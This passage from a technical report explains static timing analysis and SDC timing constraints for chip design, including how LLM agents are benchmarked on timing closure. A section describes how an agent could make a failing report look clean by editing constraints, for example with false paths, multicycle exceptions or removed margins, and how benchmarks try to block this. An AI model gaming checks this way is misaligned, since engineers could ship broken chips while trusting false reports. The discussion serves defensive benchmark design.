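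This method found the smallest variant for each of the 43 designs and cut total computing time by 45%. So far it has been tried only with Design Compiler and one 45-nanometre library, and only with area as the goal.

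## How static timing analysis decides whether a circuit is fast enough

A netlist's area is the sum of its cells' areas, but its speed depends on how the cells are connected, because every cell and wire a signal passes through delays it. Static timing analysis adds up the delays along each path and compares the total with the time the clock allows. Its inputs are the netlist, the cell library and the timing constraints.

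### A single path

Suppose a signal has to travel from one register to another in a circuit with a clock period of 1.00 nanosecond. The clock rises at time 0, and the first register's output changes 0.08 nanoseconds later. The logic between the registers takes another 0.90 nanoseconds, so the signal reaches the second register at 0.98 nanoseconds, which is called its arrival time.

The clock rises again at 1.00 nanosecond, but the signal must arrive earlier. A flip-flop stores a value reliably only if the value is steady for a short time before the clock edge, called the setup time. Here it is 0.05 nanoseconds. The constraints also reserve 0.05 nanoseconds for clock uncertainty, in case the edge comes early. Subtracting both from the clock period gives the required time, the latest the signal may arrive.

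- Arrival time = 0.08 + 0.90 = 0.98 ns
- Required time = 1.00 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.90 ns
- Slack = required time − arrival time = 0.90 − 0.98 = −0.08 ns

The signal is 0.08 nanoseconds late. With a clock period of 1.08 nanoseconds, the required time would be 0.98 nanoseconds and the slack would be zero. If this is the slowest path in the circuit, 1.08 nanoseconds is the circuit's effective clock period, and the clock can run at about 926 MHz instead of 1 GHz.

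Altera, which makes programmable chips, gives the same equations in its documentation, with extra terms for the time the clock takes to reach each register. These terms cancel out if the clock takes equally long to reach both registers.

Real timing reports follow the same steps. In an example from VLSI-DA's *Reporting Timing*, a tutorial for OpenROAD, the clock reaches a register at 0.68 nanoseconds, the register takes 0.72 to change its output, and a buffer adds 0.34, so the signal arrives at the edge of the block at 1.74 nanoseconds. The clock period is 10 nanoseconds, but the constraints reserve 2 for circuitry outside the block and 0.25 for clock uncertainty. The required time is therefore 7.75 nanoseconds, and the slack is 6.01.

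### A whole netlist

To analyse a full circuit, the tool turns the netlist into a graph. Guthaus's university lecture *Static Timing Analysis* describes the nodes as pins and the connections as cell or wire delays. The tool cuts the graph at every flip-flop, so that each path starts at a register or an input of the block and ends at a register or an output. The cuts also remove the loops normally found in a circuit, such as a counter that feeds its value back into an adder, so the tool can put the nodes in order from start to finish.

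Kim (2026), in *Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra*, gives the standard formulas. The tool works forwards through the graph to find arrival times, then backwards from the endpoints to find required times:

- arrival(v) = the maximum, over all nodes u that feed v, of arrival(u) + delay(u→v)
- required(v) = the minimum, over all nodes w that v feeds, of required(w) − delay(v→w)
- slack(v) = required(v) − arrival(v)

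The arrival time at a gate's output uses the maximum because the output may not be final until the latest input has arrived. A signal that feeds several gates has to meet the earliest of their deadlines, so its required time is the minimum.

Guthaus works through a circuit with five gates, labelled A to E here. Gate A feeds gate B, gates B and C feed gate D, and gate D feeds gate E. All other inputs arrive at time 0, and the output of gate E must be ready by 90 picoseconds (a picosecond is a thousandth of a nanosecond).

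| Gate | Delay (ps) | Arrival at output | Required at output | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| D | 20 | 80 | 70 | −10 |
| E | 20 | 100 | 90 | −10 |

The output of D settles at 80 picoseconds because C, its later input, arrives at 60 and D takes 20. Gates C, D and E each have a slack of −10 picoseconds, but they lie on the same path, so they count as one violation of 10 picoseconds.

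Making C 20 picoseconds faster would improve the result by only 10 picoseconds, because B would then be the later input to D. *TAPCO-G* (2026), which describes a system for choosing cells, gives a similar example where speeding up one branch by 5 picoseconds gains only 2. An agent that shortens the worst path may therefore gain much less than the delay it removed from that path.

A circuit with 20 sections in a chain and two routes through each section has over a million paths from end to end, but only 40 routes through individual sections. The tool processes each of those 40 routes once in each direction instead of following every path. Simulation has no such shortcut, and even for Schoeberl's 8-bit adder it would have to cover about 1.1 trillion combinations of input and register values.

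### Where the delays come from

A cell's delay is not a fixed number. The tool looks it up in the cell library using the slope of the input signal, meaning how quickly it changes between 0 and 1, and the electrical load on the output. LibreLane's *Achieving Timing Closure*, a guide for a free chip design flow, gives a simple approximation:

delay ≈ R × (C_internal + C_load)

R is the resistance of the transistors that drive the output. C_internal is the cell's own capacitance, and C_load is the capacitance of the wire and of the inputs it drives. A larger version of the cell has a lower R, so it switches a given load faster, but its inputs have more capacitance, which slows down the cell before it.

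When two signals meet at a gate, the later one may have a steep slope and the earlier one a shallow slope. Graph-based analysis conservatively combines the later arrival with the shallower slope, even though no real signal has both. Path-based analysis calculates the slopes separately for each path, which removes some false violations but takes longer. The same tool can therefore report different slack for the same netlist, depending on which analysis it runs. Lu, Hsiao and Ren's *LLM-Enhanced GPU-Optimized Physical Design at Scale* describes path-based analysis as essential for final repairs before sign-off.

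### Setup and hold

The calculation above checks for signals that arrive too late, but signals can also arrive too early. When the clock rises, a register starts to output its new value while the next register is still storing the old one. The old value must stay steady for a short time, called the hold time, after the clock rises. If the new value arrives before the hold time ends, the next register may store it a cycle early or end up in an unpredictable state. The two registers that swap values in an earlier example depend on this condition.

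Both checks depend on clock skew, which is how much later the clock reaches the receiving register than the sending one:

- Setup slack = (clock period + skew − setup time − uncertainty) − (register output delay + longest logic delay)
- Hold slack = (register output delay + shortest logic delay) − (skew + hold time)

Setup slack is the required time minus the arrival time. *E2ESlack* (2025), a paper on predicting slack, notes that hold slack is the arrival time minus the required time, because a late signal is safe for hold. An allowance for clock uncertainty can also reduce the hold slack.

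Suppose one register feeds another with no logic in between. The register output delay is 0.08 nanoseconds, the hold time is 0.03 and the skew is 0.10. The new value arrives at 0.08 nanoseconds, but the old one has to stay until 0.13, so the hold slack is −0.05 nanoseconds.

The clock period appears only in the setup formula. The setup check compares the arrival of a signal launched at one clock edge with the next edge, so a slower clock gives the signal more time. The hold check concerns what happens at both registers around the same edge, so the time until the next edge makes no difference. A chip with a setup violation may still work at a lower speed, but one with a hold violation can fail at any speed, which Guthaus says leaves the designers with an unusable chip.

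Designers usually fix a hold violation by adding buffers that delay the signal. The buffers take up area and use power, and they can cause a setup violation if a slow path also runs through them. LibreLane advises concentrating on hold violations when the clock speed is flexible, because lengthening the clock period can clear the setup violations. Lengthening the period is not an option for designs that need a fixed clock speed, such as a USB 1.1 controller, which needs a 48 MHz clock.

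Most hold violations come from clock skew, which depends on the layout, so an agent that edits RTL has little control over them. Wang and colleagues left hold repair out of *TicTacBench* for this reason. *LLM-Augmented FPGA Timing Closure* (Elsayed, 2026) describes a system that combines a language model with records of past repairs to classify timing violations. On 12 designs for programmable chips, it scored 82% overall on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, but only 24% on hold violations. Elsayed attributes the low score to missing information about where the cells were placed.

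### Summarizing thousands of slacks

A timing tool calculates a slack for every constrained endpoint. A large design has too many of these to read one by one, so two figures summarize them. Worst negative slack (WNS) is the slack of the worst violation, and total negative slack (TNS) is the sum of all the negative slacks. *TimingLLM* (Abdollahi and Kamal, 2026) defines TNS as a sum over paths, but timing tools usually count each endpoint once, using its worst path.

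The two figures can move in opposite directions. The example below uses invented results for a design with a 1.00-nanosecond clock period and for two rewrites of that design.

| Version | Violating endpoints | WNS (ns) | TNS (ns) | Effective clock period (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10, each at −0.10 | −0.10 | −1.00 | 1.10 |
| Rewrite 1 | 40, each at −0.04 | −0.04 | −1.60 | 1.04 |
| Rewrite 2 | 1, at −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 1.30 |

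Rewrite 1 improves WNS and worsens TNS. This can happen when an edit shortens the slowest path but moves some of its logic into many other paths. Rewrite 2 fixes nine endpoints and makes the tenth worse, so TNS improves and WNS worsens.

If the chip had to be manufactured as is, rewrite 1 would be better because it could run faster. Rewrite 2 might be closer to timing closure, since only one endpoint still needs work. An agent that sees only one of the two figures could discard a useful edit, or keep one that moves the problem elsewhere.

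The effective clock period depends on WNS but not on TNS. It puts designs with different clock targets on a common scale. Antmicro (2026) lists clock period minus WNS among the quantities that OpenROAD's automatic tuning tool can minimize. In one task from *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, by Liu and colleagues, an agent must reduce the effective period from 212.2 picoseconds to 210.0 or less.

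Studies treat positive slack differently. A design with 0.20 nanoseconds of slack at a 1.00-nanosecond clock period could have an effective period of 0.80 nanoseconds. Wang and colleagues count positive slack as zero, so they would report 1.00 nanoseconds. This gives no credit for exceeding the target, which makes sense for a benchmark that tests whether designs meet it.

Either version is only an estimate, because running synthesis and layout again with a new clock period can produce a different circuit.

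### Corners and deliberate margin

Cells do not have the same delay in every chip or under all conditions, so engineers repeat the analysis at several corners. LibreLane's *Timing Corners* lists three for the standard SKY130 cell library:

| Transistors | Supply voltage | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.60 V | 100 °C |
| Typical | 1.80 V | 25 °C |
| Fast | 1.95 V | −40 °C |

LibreLane also defines minimum, nominal and maximum corners for the wires, whose shapes vary slightly in manufacturing.

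Engineers check setup at slow corners, where signals are most likely to be late, and hold at fast corners, where signals are most likely to be early. VLSI-DA's *Multi-corner timing analysis* (2024) adds that the worst conditions for a particular design are hard to predict, and that modern designs can have dozens or even hundreds of corners.

*New Game, New Goal Posts*, Kahng's 2015 review of timing closure, explains some of the difficulty. Heat slows gates down at higher supply voltages, but below a certain voltage they are slower when cold. Voltage also affects gates much more than wires. In a 20-nanometre process, raising the supply from 0.7 to 1.2 volts might cut a gate's delay by about half but a wire's by only about 2%. A path with many gates can therefore be slowest at one corner, while a path with long wires is slowest at another.

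Two cells of the same design on the same chip also have slightly different delays. In a setup check, the tool allows for this by assuming slightly longer delays for the signal and slightly shorter ones for the clock on its way to the receiving register. Adding up the allowances for every cell can make the total too large. Suppose a path has 16 cells, and each cell's delay varies with a standard deviation of 5 picoseconds. Allowing three standard deviations per cell adds 240 picoseconds. But the cells are unlikely to all be slow at once. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the whole path is 5 × √16 = 20 picoseconds, so three standard deviations are only 60 picoseconds. Kahng describes newer methods that combine variations in this way.

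Tools make a similar correction for the clock. The clock signals to two registers often share some buffers, and a shared buffer can't be slow for one register and fast for the other at the same moment. Timing reports list the correction as clock reconvergence pessimism.

VLSI-DA's *STA Timing Constraints* describes clock uncertainty as an allowance for skew and for jitter, which is variation in the timing of the clock edges. Kahng writes that fixed margins like this are intended to "model what cannot be modeled". Before place and route, nobody knows the real skew, so the allowance has to cover it. Once the clock network exists, the tool can calculate the skew, and engineers usually reduce the allowance. In advanced chips, the allowance may also have to cover dips in the supply voltage.

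This margin makes the reported slack worse than it will be on most finished chips, and meeting timing with it takes larger cells and more power. Kahng calls margin "synonymous with overdesign", and Guthaus says worst-case corners are becoming too pessimistic. Some chips need less margin because they can raise their own supply voltage when they run slowly. Kahng notes that this lets engineers check setup at typical corners, but they must then decide whether a timing failure counts as a violation if a higher voltage would fix it.

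Removing margin improves the reported slack without making the circuit faster. In the example from the start of this section, setting the clock uncertainty to zero would raise the slack from −0.08 to −0.03 nanoseconds. This may be a sensible correction if the clock network is finished and the real skew is small, but otherwise it leaves the chip with less protection against timing failures.

### Why the estimate changes after routing

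A synthesized netlist lists the cells and their connections but not how far apart the cells are, so any wire delay in the timing report at this stage is a guess. Some reports leave out wire delay entirely.

The distance a signal travels can add a lot to its delay. According to LibreLane, each micrometre of wire on one of SKY130's lower metal layers has a resistance of 0.893 ohms and a capacitance of 0.145 femtofarads. Suppose a cell with a drive resistance of 3,000 ohms sends a signal along such a wire. The wire's capacitance slows the cell down, and the signal also takes time to travel along the wire. A common estimate of this travel time is half the wire's resistance times its capacitance.

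| Wire length | Extra delay in the cell | Delay along the wire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µm | 44 ps | 0.6 ps | 44 ps |
| 1,000 µm | 435 ps | 65 ps | 500 ps |

The netlist is the same in both rows. In a circuit with a 1-nanosecond clock period, the longer wire alone would use half the period. Delay along a wire grows with the square of its length, because resistance and capacitance both increase, so layout tools often divide long wires with buffers. Delay also depends on the metal layer, and SKY130's top metal layer has about a fiftieth of the resistance per micrometre.

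Layout also changes the clock and the netlist. After synthesis, the timing tool normally treats the clock as ideal, meaning it reaches every register at the same moment. The real clock network introduces skew, which can reduce the setup slack on some paths and increase it on others. According to LibreLane, hold violations normally don't appear until this network exists. The layout tools edit the netlist by replacing cells with larger ones, adding buffers and duplicating cells that drive too many others.

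LibreLane runs static timing analysis after synthesis, several times during place and route, and once more at the end. The last run is the most accurate because it uses the resistance and capacitance extracted from the finished layout. Its timing results can be better or worse than those after synthesis. Wang and colleagues found that many designs that appeared to meet their timing before place and route failed afterwards.

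A team can prepare for this by giving the layout tools a stricter target than the chip has to meet. LibreLane allows separate constraint files for place and route and for sign-off, so the team can set a clock period of 0.95 nanoseconds during layout and then check the result against the real target of 1.00. The sign-off file has to contain the real target, or the final slack will not show whether the design meets it.

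### What static timing analysis cannot check

Static timing analysis does not simulate the circuit, and its basic form does not consider what the gates compute. If an agent replaced an AND gate with an OR gate of the same delay, the slack would stay the same even though the outputs would be wrong. Functional tests and equivalence checking have to catch such errors.

Static timing analysis covers only the paths that have constraints. If the constraints don't define the clock for a group of registers, the tool has no required time to check their paths against, so it reports no violation. *Timing Report Commands* shows that Intel's timing analyser generates only some reports by default and has a separate diagnostic command that lists unconstrained paths. Altera's *Check Timing Command* checks for other gaps, including loops of logic with no register in them, which the tool can't analyse properly.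 Positive slack is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is fast enough unless the engineer also knows which paths the tool left out.

Another limitation is that static timing analysis includes false paths, which are paths in the netlist that can never carry a signal. In an example from LibreLane, a slow path goes through two selectors in a row, using the input called A on each. But the circuit always gives the selectors opposite settings, so they can never both choose A. Because the timing tool analyzes only the connections, it may still report a violation on this path, and the layout tools may then waste area on speeding it up.

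Some tools take the gates' functions into account. Lecture slides from NTHU, a university in Taiwan, call this functional timing analysis and describe it as accurate but slow to cover a whole circuit. Static analysis is the industry standard because it can handle large designs, but someone has to identify the false paths.

Static timing analysis can also be too optimistic and miss real violations, which is usually worse than reporting unnecessary ones. Cell libraries normally assume that only one input of a gate changes at a time. Kahng reports detailed simulations of a two-input 28-nanometre gate. When both inputs fell together, the delay could be less than half the single-input value, so a hold check using the library's figure could miss a signal that arrives too early. When both rose together, the delay could be over 10% longer than the single-input value.

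A timing report also gives limited help with fixing violations. *A Symbolic Execution Framework for Symbolic Timing Analysis of Digital Integrated Circuits* (2026) criticizes traditional static timing analysis for not identifying their root cause. The report lists the delay of every cell on a slow path, but an engineer or agent still has to work out which RTL produced those cells and whether a different structure would be faster.

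Engineers mark false paths by writing timing exceptions in the constraint file. They can also declare a multicycle path, which gives a signal more than one clock cycle to arrive. This is valid if, for example, the receiving register stores a new value only every third cycle. The tool cannot confirm that an exception is correct, and VLSI-DA warns that a misplaced one "hides a real violation and ships a broken chip". Gate-level simulation with realistic delays can sometimes expose the mistake.

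## How editing timing constraints can make a report look clean

A timing tool cannot check the constraint file against the real clock, the neighbouring circuits or the designer's intentions, so an edit to the constraints can turn a failing report into a passing one without making any signal faster. Engineers also make such edits routinely to correct mistakes in the constraint file.

Most constraint files use Synopsys Design Constraints (SDC), a format that began with Synopsys's tools and now works with those of many other companies. An SDC file is a list of commands that describe the circuit or its surroundings, and each description may be true or false.

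### What the commands state

| Command | What it states | Example of proper use |
|---|---|---|
| `create_clock` | A clock with this period enters the circuit here | The 17.4-nanosecond clock of the ibex processor |
| `create_generated_clock` | The circuit makes this clock from another one | A divider that halves the clock speed |
| `set_input_delay` | A signal from outside arrives this long after the clock edge | A neighbouring block that needs 2 nanoseconds to produce its output |
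| `set_output_delay` | Circuitry outside needs this much of the clock period | Logic in the next block that the signal still has to cross |
| `set_clock_uncertainty` | The clock edge may be off by this much | An allowance for skew and jitter before layout |
| `set_false_path` | These paths have no deadline | Test logic that is idle in normal use |
| `set_multicycle_path` | Signals on these paths have several cycles to arrive | A register that stores only every second cycle |
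| `set_clock_groups -asynchronous` | These clocks have no fixed relationship | Clocks from two separate oscillators |
| `set_case_analysis` | This signal stays at 0 or at 1 | A test-mode pin that stays at 0 in normal use |

A wrong clock definition affects every path that depends on that clock. In an example from VLSI-DA, a circuit multiplies a 20 MHz reference clock by eight. The reference period is 50 nanoseconds, so the generated clock's period is 50 / 8 = 6.25 nanoseconds. If the constraint file gave the factor as four, the tool would allow 12.5 nanoseconds for logic that has only 6.25.

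Input and output delays divide the clock period between a block and its neighbours. In the OpenROAD timing report from the previous section, the constraints reserved 2 of the 10 nanoseconds for circuitry outside the block, and the slack was 6.01 nanoseconds. Setting this reserve to zero would raise the slack to 8.01 nanoseconds, although that circuitry would still need its 2 nanoseconds. Deleting the command that sets the reserve would normally leave the output with no deadline.

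Two clocks from separate oscillators drift relative to each other, so no fixed deadline makes sense for a signal that crosses between them. According to AMD's *Defining Clock Groups and CDC Constraints* (2026), Vivado checks the paths between all clocks by default. The `set_clock_groups` command turns off these checks in both directions between the named groups, while a false path between two clocks turns them off only in the specified direction. The crossing signal needs a synchronizer, usually two flip-flops in a row, to keep an unstable value from spreading. Ordinary timing analysis does not confirm that the circuit has one. If the two clocks come from the same source and have a fixed relationship, a single `set_clock_groups` command can remove thousands of real deadlines.

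Constant settings let engineers analyse one operating mode at a time. A chip might have a selector that passes normal data when the test-mode pin is 0 and test data when it is 1. With the pin fixed at 0, the tool ignores the route for test data, which might run only with a slow clock. A second analysis with the pin fixed at 1 has to cover that route. Fixing a signal that changes during normal operation would remove paths that the chip uses from the analysis.

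Altera's *Set False Path Dialog Box (set_false_path)* gives test logic as a typical use of false paths, along with any other path that is irrelevant to the circuit's operation. In Efinix's software for programmable chips, the `set_false_path` command removes both the setup check and the hold check unless the user names only one, according to the company's *set_false_path Constraint*. Someone who adds a false path to remove a setup violation, where a signal arrives too late, may therefore also hide a hold violation, which can make a chip fail at any clock speed.

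### Multicycle paths and their hold check

Suppose a slow multiplier lies between two registers, and an enable signal lets both registers store a value only on every second clock edge. Each result has two cycles to settle, so the normal one-cycle deadline is stricter than necessary. An engineer can correct this with a multicycle exception with a setup value of 2. Efinix's *set_multicycle_path Constraint* explains that a value of N adds N − 1 clock periods to the time allowed.

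A multicycle path exception has to match what the circuit does. AMD's *Adding Multicycle Path Constraints* (2026) restricts it to paths where at least one of the two clocks has no active edge in some cycles. If the receiving register stores a value every cycle, it will store the multiplier's result halfway through the calculation.

Changing the setup deadline also moves the hold check. Efinix's *Understanding Multicycle Constraints* explains that, by default, the hold check uses the clock edge one cycle before the setup deadline. On an ordinary path, this is the edge that launches the signal. With a 1-nanosecond clock period, the two-cycle exception moves the setup deadline from 1 to 2 nanoseconds, so the hold check moves from 0 to 1 nanosecond.

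The moved check makes no sense for this circuit, because neither register stores anything at 1 nanosecond. If the hold time is 0.03 nanoseconds and the fastest route through the multiplier delivers a new value at 0.40, the results are:

- Hold slack with only the setup exception = 0.40 − (1.00 + 0.03) = −0.63 ns
- Hold slack after moving the check back to time 0 = 0.40 − (0.00 + 0.03) = +0.37 ns

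Layout tools would try to repair the false violation by adding buffers that delay the signal by 0.63 nanoseconds, which would waste area and power. To prevent this, engineers add a second command with a hold value of 1, which moves the hold check back by one cycle. A setup value of N normally needs a hold value of N − 1 when both registers use the same clock.

This pair of values is easy to get wrong. Altera's timing checker counts the setup exceptions that have no explicit hold exception. In Efinix's software, a command that names neither setup nor hold applies its value to both. A value of 2 for both would move the hold check to the clock edge before the signal starts, where it could no longer catch a signal that arrives too early.

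A billauer.co.il tutorial on timing for programmable chips uses the correct pair, 2 and 1, but advises most readers to avoid the exception. If a design easily meets its timing without it, the possible gain does not justify the risk of a mistake.

### Four edits to one failing path

On the failing path from the previous section, the signal arrives at 0.98 nanoseconds. The required time is 0.90 (the 1.00-nanosecond clock period minus 0.05 each for setup time and clock uncertainty), so the slack is −0.08. Four different edits to the constraint file would change this result:

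- A clock period of 1.10 ns moves the required time to 1.00, so the slack is +0.02.
- A clock uncertainty of zero moves the required time to 0.95, so the slack is −0.03.
- A two-cycle exception moves the required time to 1.90, so the slack is +0.92.
- A false path removes the required time, so the path disappears from the report.

If nobody reruns synthesis or layout, the gates and wires are the same in all four cases, and the signal still arrives at 0.98 nanoseconds.

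The effective clock period reveals only some of these edits. For this comparison, suppose every other path in the circuit has at least 0.10 nanoseconds of slack under the original constraints. The last two columns show the results for both ways of treating positive slack.

| Constraint edit | Worst slack in the circuit (ns) | Effective period (ns) | Effective period if positive slack counts as zero (ns) |
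|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Clock period of 1.10 ns | +0.02 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| No clock uncertainty | −0.03 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Two-cycle exception | +0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| False path | +0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Lengthening the clock period turns a violation into positive slack but does not improve the effective period. This edit is legitimate if the specification allows the chip to run at 909 MHz instead of 1 GHz. A report that gives only the slack would not show the loss of speed.

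Shortening the target period reduces slack, and it can be a useful way to get more optimization from the tools. *Automated QoR improvement in OpenROAD with coding agents* (2026) tested an agent's timing strategy with target periods 15% shorter than the original for most designs and 50% shorter for ariane136. The study measured the gains in effective clock period.

Removing the clock uncertainty improves the path's slack by 0.05 nanoseconds, the same as making the logic 0.05 nanoseconds faster. A reader can't tell from the slack figure alone which change was made. Removing the uncertainty may be legitimate once the clock network exists, but this path would be 0.03 nanoseconds late even with a perfect clock.

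The two exceptions distort the effective period most. They remove the path from the worst-slack calculation, so the next-slowest path sets the effective period at 0.90 nanoseconds, or about 1.11 GHz, although the circuit can run at only about 926 MHz. Counting positive slack as zero limits the apparent gain, but the report would still wrongly show that the circuit meets its 1-nanosecond target.

If the tools run synthesis and layout again, an incorrect timing exception can make the circuit slower. The tools concentrate on paths with tight deadlines and can use smaller, slower cells elsewhere. Intel's *Setting Timing Constraints* notes that multicycle and false path exceptions can improve area utilization. That is a benefit when the exception is correct, but an incorrect one may improve the slack, area and power figures while making the path even slower.

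### Wildcards and missing clocks

An SDC command can apply to one path or to every path that matches a pattern. A pattern avoids listing 64 names for a 64-bit connection, but it can match more than the author intended. *Enhancing SDC Verification in SoCs* shows a false path that applies to every path through a signal matching `ic_enable*`, where the asterisk stands for any further characters. The pattern matches signals in the paper's diagram including `ic_enable`, `ic_enable_reg` and `ic_enable_sync`.

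The pattern is too broad if the engineer meant to exempt only the signal that crosses between two clocks. It would also remove the deadline check on signals that have already passed through a synchronizer, even though those signals belong to the new clock and have a normal deadline.

Patterns can also affect code added later. Suppose an agent adds a counter called ic_enable_count to the RTL. Its name matches the pattern, so the timing tool may ignore paths through it even though nobody edited the constraint file.

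A broad false path can also override more careful constraints. According to Efinix's *Timing Exceptions*, when a path has several exceptions, the company's tools give priority first to clock groups, then to false paths, then to explicit maximum and minimum delays, and finally to multicycle paths. If an engineer gives a path two cycles and someone else adds a wildcard false path that matches it, the path has no deadline.

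Missing clocks can hide larger parts of a design from timing analysis. Suppose an agent renames a clock input from `clk` to `clk_main` in the RTL, but the constraint file still defines a clock at `clk`. Some tools print only a warning and continue. The registers connected to the renamed input then have no clock, so the tool reports no violations for the paths between them.

A change inside the circuit can have a similar effect. If an agent adds a clock divider but no generated clock definition, the registers that use the divided clock may have no timing constraint. In a block with 1,000 registers, a report with no violations might then cover only 600 of them. An agent could do either without intending to cheat, and a functional testbench would pass both, because RTL simulation does not read the SDC file.

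### When the constraints are wrong

A circuit can be fast enough and still show negative slack. *CLOSER-Bench* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that take designs through several stages, lists an incorrect constraint as a possible cause of negative slack after routing, along with the RTL's structure, the placement of large blocks and the tool settings. If the constraint is wrong, an agent that can change only the RTL might spend hours speeding up a path that never carries a signal.

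Correcting the constraint file can also improve the chip. When engineers mark a path as false and it really is, the layout tools can stop using area on it and work on paths that matter. But many corrections make the report worse. Adding a missing clock, for instance, can reveal hundreds of existing violations. An agent rewarded only for better slack has no incentive to make such a correction.

Language models can write valid SDC but have difficulty with false paths. In their survey of agent systems, Liu and colleagues report results for LLM4SDC, a 2026 system in which several agents turn written descriptions of timing requirements into constraint files. It scored about 1.00 for correct syntax and 0.93 for semantic fidelity (whether the commands have the intended meaning), but only 0.67 for accuracy on false paths.

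That accuracy figure suggests that about one in three false-path decisions was wrong. Missing a false path wastes area and effort, but marking a path as false when it isn't can hide a real violation, which is more dangerous. The figure does not show how many errors were of this second kind.

According to the survey, LLM4SDC's constraints also improved slack by 29.4%, reduced power by 1.15% and increased area by 0.27%. The power and area figures indicate that the implemented circuit changed, so some of the improvement in slack may be real. But slack also depends on the constraints, so some of the improvement could come from removing valid deadlines from some paths.

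Elsayed's timing system, mentioned earlier for its poor results on hold violations, also writes constraint edits to fix violations. It draws on 234 prepared constraint patterns and 1,523 records of past repairs. Its edits reduced the worst negative slack by 56% on average, with reductions of 62% for signal-processing designs and 49% for AI accelerators. Elsayed notes that the accelerators may need RTL changes as well.

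The system scored perfectly at recognizing violations on multicycle paths, so many of its exceptions could be legitimate corrections if it also chose the right registers. But a false exception would reduce the violation just as much as a valid one, so the 56% doesn't show that the edits were correct. Elsayed warns that language models can hallucinate incorrect constraints.

### Constraint edits in benchmarks

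Benchmarks differ on whether agents may edit constraints. In *TicTacBench*, by Wang and colleagues, the agent receives the SDC file as part of the task and returns only new RTL. The agent therefore cannot improve its result by changing the timing constraints, but the benchmark also does not test whether it can recognize a bad constraint.

Agents can edit the timing constraints in POSTEDA-BENCH, the benchmark in Liu and colleagues' *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*. Each of its power, performance and area tasks is a complete OpenROAD project with RTL, tool settings, an SDC file and the results of an earlier run. Liu and colleagues describe the tool settings and the SDC file as the main files for the agent to edit. In one example prompt, the agent is asked to lower the effective clock period and explicitly invited to change the design configuration or timing constraints.

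Tool settings alone cannot meet some performance targets. For these, the paper lists three possible remedies: pipelining, retiming (moving registers to balance the delays between them) and changes to the design constraints (SDC).

The agent's editing tool locks five variables in the settings files: the manufacturing platform, the design's name, its nickname, the list of Verilog files and the location of the SDC constraint file. The agent therefore cannot make the project use a different constraint file, but it can rewrite the existing one. The benchmark also blocks access to a file that contains the reference solution.

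A successful run must meet the targets and pass a simulation that compares the original and modified RTL, though the benchmark skips the simulation for designs without a suitable testbench, mostly processor cores. Neither condition tests whether a timing exception is valid. RTL simulation doesn't model gate delays, so a false two-cycle exception doesn't change its outputs.

An agent might meet the example prompt's target, a reduction from 212.2 to 210.0 picoseconds, with a small edit to the SDC file. If the file contained a clock uncertainty of 5 picoseconds, reducing it to 2 would lower the effective period to 209.2 without changing any gates. This case is hypothetical, and Liu and colleagues do not report that any agent did it. There are also good reasons to let agents edit the file, such as setting a stricter target for the tools.

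*CLOSER-Bench* also allows SDC edits in its layout tasks, but its design adds an audit of unconstrained paths, which Zhou and colleagues say prevents agents from evading timing checks. Such an audit can find registers that have lost their clock, but it would probably miss a false two-cycle exception, because the path still has a deadline. The layout tasks and their final checks were incomplete when the paper appeared, so the paper has no results on whether agents try to evade timing checks through SDC edits.

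### How to justify an exception

The best evidence for a false path is a proof that no signal can travel along it. LibreLane's two-selector example from the previous section is simple enough to prove by hand. The slow signal passes the first selector only if a control signal s is 1, and the second only if NOT s is 1. Passing both would require s AND (NOT s) to be 1, which is impossible.

This proof assumes that s stays steady while the signal travels. If s can change late in the cycle, the engineer also has to check when the selectors settle. In larger circuits, a formal tool can collect the conditions along a path and search for a combination of inputs and register values that satisfies all of them. It may also have to prove that the circuit can never reach some combinations of register values.

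A multicycle exception needs a proof about when registers store values. For a two-cycle path, if the sending register changes at one clock edge, the receiving register must not store a value at the next edge. In the multiplier example, both registers use the same enable signal, so it is enough to prove that the signal is never 1 at two edges in a row.

That property can stop being true after an RTL edit. Suppose the multiplier takes 1.6 nanoseconds, the clock period is 1 nanosecond, and an agent doubles the number of results per second by enabling the registers every cycle. The functional tests could still pass if they allow the faster output, because RTL simulation treats the multiplier as instantaneous. The timing report would also stay clean, because the constraint file still gives the path two cycles. But the chip would store wrong results. Equivalence checking might catch the change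 in behaviour, but if the specification required more results per second, that difference would be expected. Trying to prove the property again after the edit would expose the invalid exception.

When a formal tool cannot complete a proof, engineers can turn the property into an assertion, a condition that the simulator checks during every test. Singh and Sarma describe assertions for multicycle paths and false paths in *GLS Shift Over Through Timing Constraint Verification*. For a multicycle path, the assertion checks whether the register updates in the specified cycle. For a false path, it checks for changes at the destination that should not happen. Singh and Sarma, who work for Cadence, which sells verification software, point out that gate-level simulation often misses constraint errors.

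Assertions catch a mistake only if a test triggers it. If the tests never use the multiplier, an assertion about its registers will pass without having checked anything. Siemens' simulator therefore measures constraint coverage, the parts of the SDC file that the tests have checked, according to Verification Academy's *A Guide to SDC-based Timing Intent Verification with Questa One*. High coverage can require a lot of simulation. *Enhancing SDC Verification in SoCs* used machine learning to select tests, which reduced their number from 78 to 19 and the running time from 27 hours to 10.

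Reports of missing constraints take much less work to produce, and engineers can run them after every edit. Efinix's *check_timing Constraint* lists five default checks, which detect registers without a clock, flip-flop inputs without a clock relationship, inputs without an input delay, outputs without an output delay, and clock pins connected to several clocks. A clean result means the constraint file is more complete, but the values in it may still be wrong.

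Some constraints depend on facts outside the RTL. Analysing the code cannot prove that the product may run at 909 MHz, that a neighbouring block needs only 1 nanosecond or that two clock inputs come from separate oscillators. A person has to check these assumptions against the specification, the neighbouring design or the circuit board. *Enhancing SDC Verification in SoCs* describes a false path between two clocks that can look reasonable within a block but is wrong in the complete chip, which ties those clocks together.

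Reviewers need a record of each change and the reason for it. Intel's *AN 1016* (2024) describes a report that lists, in chronological order, all changes to each constraint while the software processes a design. Version control can provide a similar record of an agent's edits. It also helps to run timing analysis on the same netlist with and without an exception. If an agent describes an exception as a fix for one slow path but it removes the timing requirement from 900 endpoints, its pattern is probably too broad. A team can also lock the constraint file and have the agent propose changes, so that someone reviews each one before it affects the reported slack.

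## How power is estimated

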